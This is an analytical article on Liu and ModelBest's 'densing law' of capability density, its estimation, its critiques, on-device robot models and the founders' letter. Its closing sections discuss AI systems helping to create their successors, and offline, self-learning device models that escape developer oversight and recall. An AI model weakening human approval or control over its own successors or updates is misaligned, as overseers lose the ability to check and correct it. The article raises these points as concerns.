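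In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they are some months behind the strongest American models, whose developers keep the weights private. That gap is roughly as long as the one between o1 and R1, even though the strongest models have improved quickly since then.

OpenAI's report said another shock on the scale of R1 was possible, and that it might come from Chinese hardware. According to NetEase's account, Zhipu, the GLM developer, took a step in that direction by working with Huawei to train an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips.

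## Where Liu says language-model research is heading

Liu expects language models to advance mainly by getting more capability out of each parameter, which he and his colleagues measure as "capability density". They claim that the highest capability density among open models grows exponentially, a trend they named the densing law. If they are right, models small enough for a phone will match today's large ones within a few years. The trend would also ease China's chip shortage, because smaller models need less hardware to run.

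### How capability density works

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure in *Densing Law of LLMs*, a paper with ten authors, including Liu. They ask how large a standard "reference" model would have to be to score as well as the model they are studying. That size is the model's effective size, and its density is

ρ = effective size / actual size

Nobody has a reference model of every size, so the team estimates the effective size with two fitted curves.

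The first curve describes how loss falls as a model grows. Loss here is the cross-entropy loss of pre-training, but the team counts it only over the answers to benchmark questions and the reasoning steps that lead to them. They trained six sizes of reference model, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They then fitted the formula

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants.

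The second curve turns loss into a benchmark score. The small reference models mostly score no better than guessing, so the team used stronger models for this step, including ModelBest's MiniCPM-3 series. The curve is S-shaped, flat near guessing level, steep in the middle and flat again near the highest possible score. With D fixed at one trillion tokens, the team can use both curves in reverse to convert any model's score into a loss and then into an effective size.

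Suppose a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model. Its density is 8/4 = 2. If the best density then doubles to 4, a model with 2 billion parameters can reach the same score.

### How fast density has grown

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open base models, which are models that have had pre-training but no instruction tuning or RLHF. They used five benchmarks covering knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Meta's Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B and ModelBest's MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 in 2024. The team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density so far:

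ln ρ_max = At + B

The growth rate A came to about 0.0073 per day, so density doubled about every 95 days (ln 2 / 0.0073). The paper's opening summary rounds A to 0.007 and gives a doubling time of 3.3 months.

The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covers 51 models and finds a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. The only available figure for the fit is second-hand, from a blog summary by Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing. The summary, *Two‑Year‑Old Chinese Forecast Gains Global Consensus*, gives an R² of 0.934, where 1 would mean that every point lies on the line.

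| | Paper, December 2024 | Journal version, November 2025 | ModelBest slides, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Capability density | Capability density | "Knowledge density" |
| Models | 29 | 51 | Not given |
| Period | From February 2023 | February 2023 to April 2025 | Previous four years |
| R² | 0.912 (about 0.93 in the summary) | 0.934 | Not given |
| Doubling time | 3.3 months | 3.5 months | 8 months |
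| Growth per year | about 12-fold | about 11-fold | about 3-fold |

The close fit is less impressive than it looks because the line runs through successive records, which can only rise. Even uneven progress would therefore produce a fairly smooth upward trend.

The slower figure comes from ModelBest's 2024 slides on on-device models, which have no named speaker. The company defined knowledge density as a model's capability divided by the number of parameters used in the computation. Many models use all their parameters, but some large ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, use only a fraction at a time. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would make its density 18 times lower. ModelBest did not say how it measured capability. Its main example was that a MiniCPM model with 2.4 billion parameters could do in 2024 what GPT-3 had needed 175 billion to do in 2020. That is a 73-fold reduction, or about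 six halvings in four years, which is consistent with one halving every eight months.

The slides also cover the years before ChatGPT, when progress was slower, but this explains only part of the difference. Xiao and colleagues estimated the earlier pace too, using one benchmark, and their slope of 0.0048 gives a doubling time of about 4.7 months. The term "the densing law" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified, since over three years the two rates give density increases of roughly 23-fold and more than 1,000-fold.

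Falling prices give some independent support for the faster rate. Xiao and colleagues found that the cheapest model at least as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022 and $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold drop. They attribute part of the drop to better software for running models. Competition may also have cut sellers' margins, so prices cannot show how much of the drop came from density.

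### How well the law stands up

Some developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks or let test material into the training data. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates scores. They tried to limit the problem by leaving out instruction-tuned models, and proposed using newly written tests. According to the blog summary, the fit in the later version rose to 0.953 after a filter for such contamination. This is somewhat reassuring, but a better fit does not prove that the slope is right, because contamination that grew steadily over the years would also have produced a straight line, but one that is too steep.

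The choice of reference model is a more serious weakness. If a different reference family needed twice as many parameters at every score, all densities would double and the growth rate would stay the same. If it needed twice as many at low scores and four times as many at high ones, the growth rate would change too. Small errors in the loss also matter because loss falls so slowly with size. With α at 0.1, and ignoring the data term, doubling a reference model's size would cut its loss by only 7 percent, so a 7 percent error in the loss would make the density wrong by a factor of two.

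The team also had to extrapolate a long way. A density of 3 for Gemma-2-9B implies a reference model of about 27 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, but the largest reference model they trained had 0.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 50 billion tokens. The loss-to-score curve predicted the scores of two larger models well, but that check did not cover the size-to-loss curve.

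In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence, who gave only their first names, called the paper "very suspect", partly because it relied on tiny in-house reference models. They also asked why the law counts parameters instead of computation, since developers might be spending more computation on small models. Xiao and colleagues' own explanation supports this suspicion. They attribute the rise in density largely to more and better data, and note that Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. For models of equal size, training on the larger amount takes more than ten times as much computation. Phone owners still benefit from more capable small models, but the law cannot show that intelligence now takes less computation to produce.

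Another doubt is whether small models can keep improving without large ones to learn from. Xiao and colleagues compared several models pruned or distilled from larger ones. Most were less dense than the originals, perhaps because they had too little training. The exception, Gemma-2-9B, was among the densest models in the study. Google distilled it from a 27-billion-parameter model, so at least one of the records behind the law depended on a larger model. DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 later showed how much a small model could gain from distillation. If density grows this way, someone still has to pay to train the large models.

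The densing law also doesn't measure what the largest models can do. It covers only open base models and excludes the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer, which the team left for future work. Llama-3.1-405B was one of the best open models of 2024 but not one of the densest. Xiao and colleagues consider such large models inefficient and want developers to aim for density instead. That is sensible for a company whose models have to fit on a phone, but a laboratory trying to solve a problem no model has solved may reasonably prefer the bigger model, and the densing law is not a reason against that choice.

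ModelBest, which sells on-device models, benefits if people believe the law. Five of the paper's ten authors gave the company as their affiliation, though Liu gave only Tsinghua. The reference models used a MiniCPM model's training data. In the paper's main example, MiniCPM's 2.4-billion-parameter model matched a 7-billion-parameter model that the French company Mistral had released four months earlier. None of this makes the result wrong, but it is a good reason to repeat the measurement with somebody else's reference models.

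### What a small model cannot store

The best outside test of the law concerns memory for facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) argued that skills such as reasoning can be compressed into fewer parameters, but an arbitrary fact, such as the year a particular bridge opened, takes up a certain amount of space however good the training is. Li put 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity to language models and compared 100 open-weight ones, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to see whether newer models knew more than older ones of the same size.

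If factual recall followed the densing law, scores at a fixed model size should have risen by about 1.29 percentage points a month. The estimated increase was only 0.13 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no improvement. By contrast, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

Li described this as a falsification of the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis on an earlier version of the data and found many faults, including ambiguous or wrong answers to about 9 percent of the questions, but the trend stayed flat in all their checks. They concluded that it refutes the law only for recall of obscure facts, which they said the law was never meant to cover. Their conclusion is mostly fair, although Xiao and colleagues describe one of their own five benchmarks, MMLU,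 as a test of knowledge. In Li's data, MMLU scores did improve for models of a fixed size, by 0.58 points a month, perhaps because the test covers more common knowledge and also rewards reasoning.

The result means that a small on-device model may come to reason like a much larger one without knowing as much. Developers can make up for the missing knowledge by letting the model look things up. ModelBest and the robot maker Leju already do this with a guide robot for exhibition halls, which answers visitors' questions offline from stored documents.

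### From phones to robots

In July 2026 ModelBest released its first models for robots, and Liu explained the move to reporters at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. According to Zhidongxi, he said that AI needs robotics to reach the physical world, and that robots will be an important kind of next-generation device. Language models can think and plan, and ModelBest had spent three years adding sight and hearing, but the models still lacked the ability to act.

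Liu said that robot models had not yet found even their "ChatGPT moment". The internet supplied the text for language models but lacks the data robots need, so companies have to collect that data from robots interacting with their surroundings. He expected robotics to spend the next three to five years repeating the path of language models, which learned general knowledge first and specialized afterward. He compared this to educating a bright university student before training them as a programmer.

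One of the new models, MiniCPM-RobotManip, has 1.5 billion parameters, and ModelBest says it performs about as well as models with 3 to 4 billion. It keeps the last minute of camera input in memory and takes 120 milliseconds per decision, about half the time that π0.5, a rival model, needs. ModelBest measured that speed on an H100, a data-center chip, so the result is weak evidence of how fast the model would run inside a robot. The other model, MiniCPM-RobotTrack, is better evidence for the on-device approach because it lets a commercial robot dog follow a person using only the dog's own camera and processor, with a delay of about 180 milliseconds.

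Liu said ModelBest would make only the models and leave the robots' bodies to partners. He said a company could do everything itself, as Apple does, if it had a Steve Jobs, but ModelBest had not found one.

He also forecast that on-device models would need another one to three years to reach the level of that year's Claude or GPT-5.6. The densing law implies a similar timeline under plausible assumptions. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models, but suppose one has a trillion parameters. If capability density doubles every 3.5 months, an equally capable model would need about 93 billion parameters after one year, which is too many for a phone, and about 9 billion after two. Liu's forecast therefore requires the trend to continue at nearly that rate. Even then, Li's result suggests that the small model would store fewer facts, and the largest models would have improved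 in the meantime.

### AI creating AI

On a panel at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference on June 12, 2026, Liu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) reported in *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026). He said that machines took over repetitive physical work and, at the furthest point of that process, began making machines. AI is now taking over repetitive mental work, so he saw AI creating AI as the inevitable mark of an advanced stage. He added that people's own agency (主体性) should still be the outermost driving force.

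The other panelists talked more about the obstacles. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's language-model team, said that the best models still lagged behind top researchers mainly in asking worthwhile questions, though the gap was shrinking. An Bo of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore doubted that a weak AI system could improve itself without feedback from real users. According to *AI制造AI？* (2026), a Weibo post by China Times (华夏时报), Zhu Jun of Tsinghua similarly argued from information theory that such self-improvement needs new information from outside.

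Liu seems to accept much of this. On the same panel, he said Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in valuation largely because it focused on programming, where users' feedback on its code supplied data for improving the models. He thought other fields could progress faster if they built similar feedback loops. In that account, people remain part of the process, at least as a source of data.

However, it is unclear from Liu's remark about agency whether he meant that people would be in charge or would only supply data, which is a much weaker role. A person could set a goal while AI systems chose the data, ran the experiments and judged the results. That person would formally be the outermost driving force but might be unable to tell whether the new model was safe. Liu also said that human agency *should* have this place, which expresses a hope. The reports do not record him explaining who would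 approve a new model, or how anyone would stop the process if it went wrong. His comparison with factory machines leaves out this difficulty, because a machine tool that makes another machine tool follows a human design, but an AI system that helps to create its successor may influence what that successor is like.

### The founders' letter

In August 2026 Liu, Li Dahai and ModelBest's other founders sent their staff a letter for the company's fourth anniversary, and Zhidongxi published it in full. The founders wrote it jointly to motivate employees, so its wording cannot be attributed to Liu alone. They write that computing split into supercomputers, cloud services and personal devices, and that general intelligence will split the same way into super, cloud and on-device intelligence. They do not say whether "super intelligence" (超级智能) means a system that surpasses people or just the largest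 models of the day.

They expect the on-device kind to matter most, and argue that the world's devices together have more than ten times the computing power of its clouds. That comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because the power is scattered among phones and cars that mostly sit idle, and nobody can easily combine it to train or run one large model. It is more relevant to the future they describe, with billions of small assistants.

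The founders also claim that the density curve is getting steeper because models now help to improve themselves, but they give no figures for this. The published doubling time went from 3.3 months to 3.5, which if anything suggests a slight slowdown, though the journal data end in April 2025 and the effect could be more recent. The founders expect the curve to lead to models that match or exceed human intelligence in the real world on less than 30 watts, about the power a human brain uses. They also want ModelBest to explore "AI making AI" as a way to produce models.

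The clearest safety benefit the founders describe is privacy. Every device could have an assistant that constantly perceives, thinks and decides while its data never leave the device. A month earlier, Liu had told reporters that devices could help collect data and that some of the work would happen in the cloud. The two statements are compatible if users choose what to share, but neither he nor the letter explains the arrangement. The founders also expect robots to take over dangerous work in mines.

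They want models that decide, act and learn on their own, but they say nothing about human oversight. One of their examples is a car that keeps making decisions in a tunnel after it loses its connection. Working offline is useful there, but the manufacturer cannot see a mistake as it happens or intervene. Learning on the device makes oversight harder, since a model that changes with use may no longer behave as it did when its developers tested it. If the weights are open, the developers also cannot recall a faulty version. Liu wants ModelBest's model to act as a robot's "brain" while the manufacturer's own software handles fast movements without input from it, so if the robot injured someone, it would be unclear which company was responsible.
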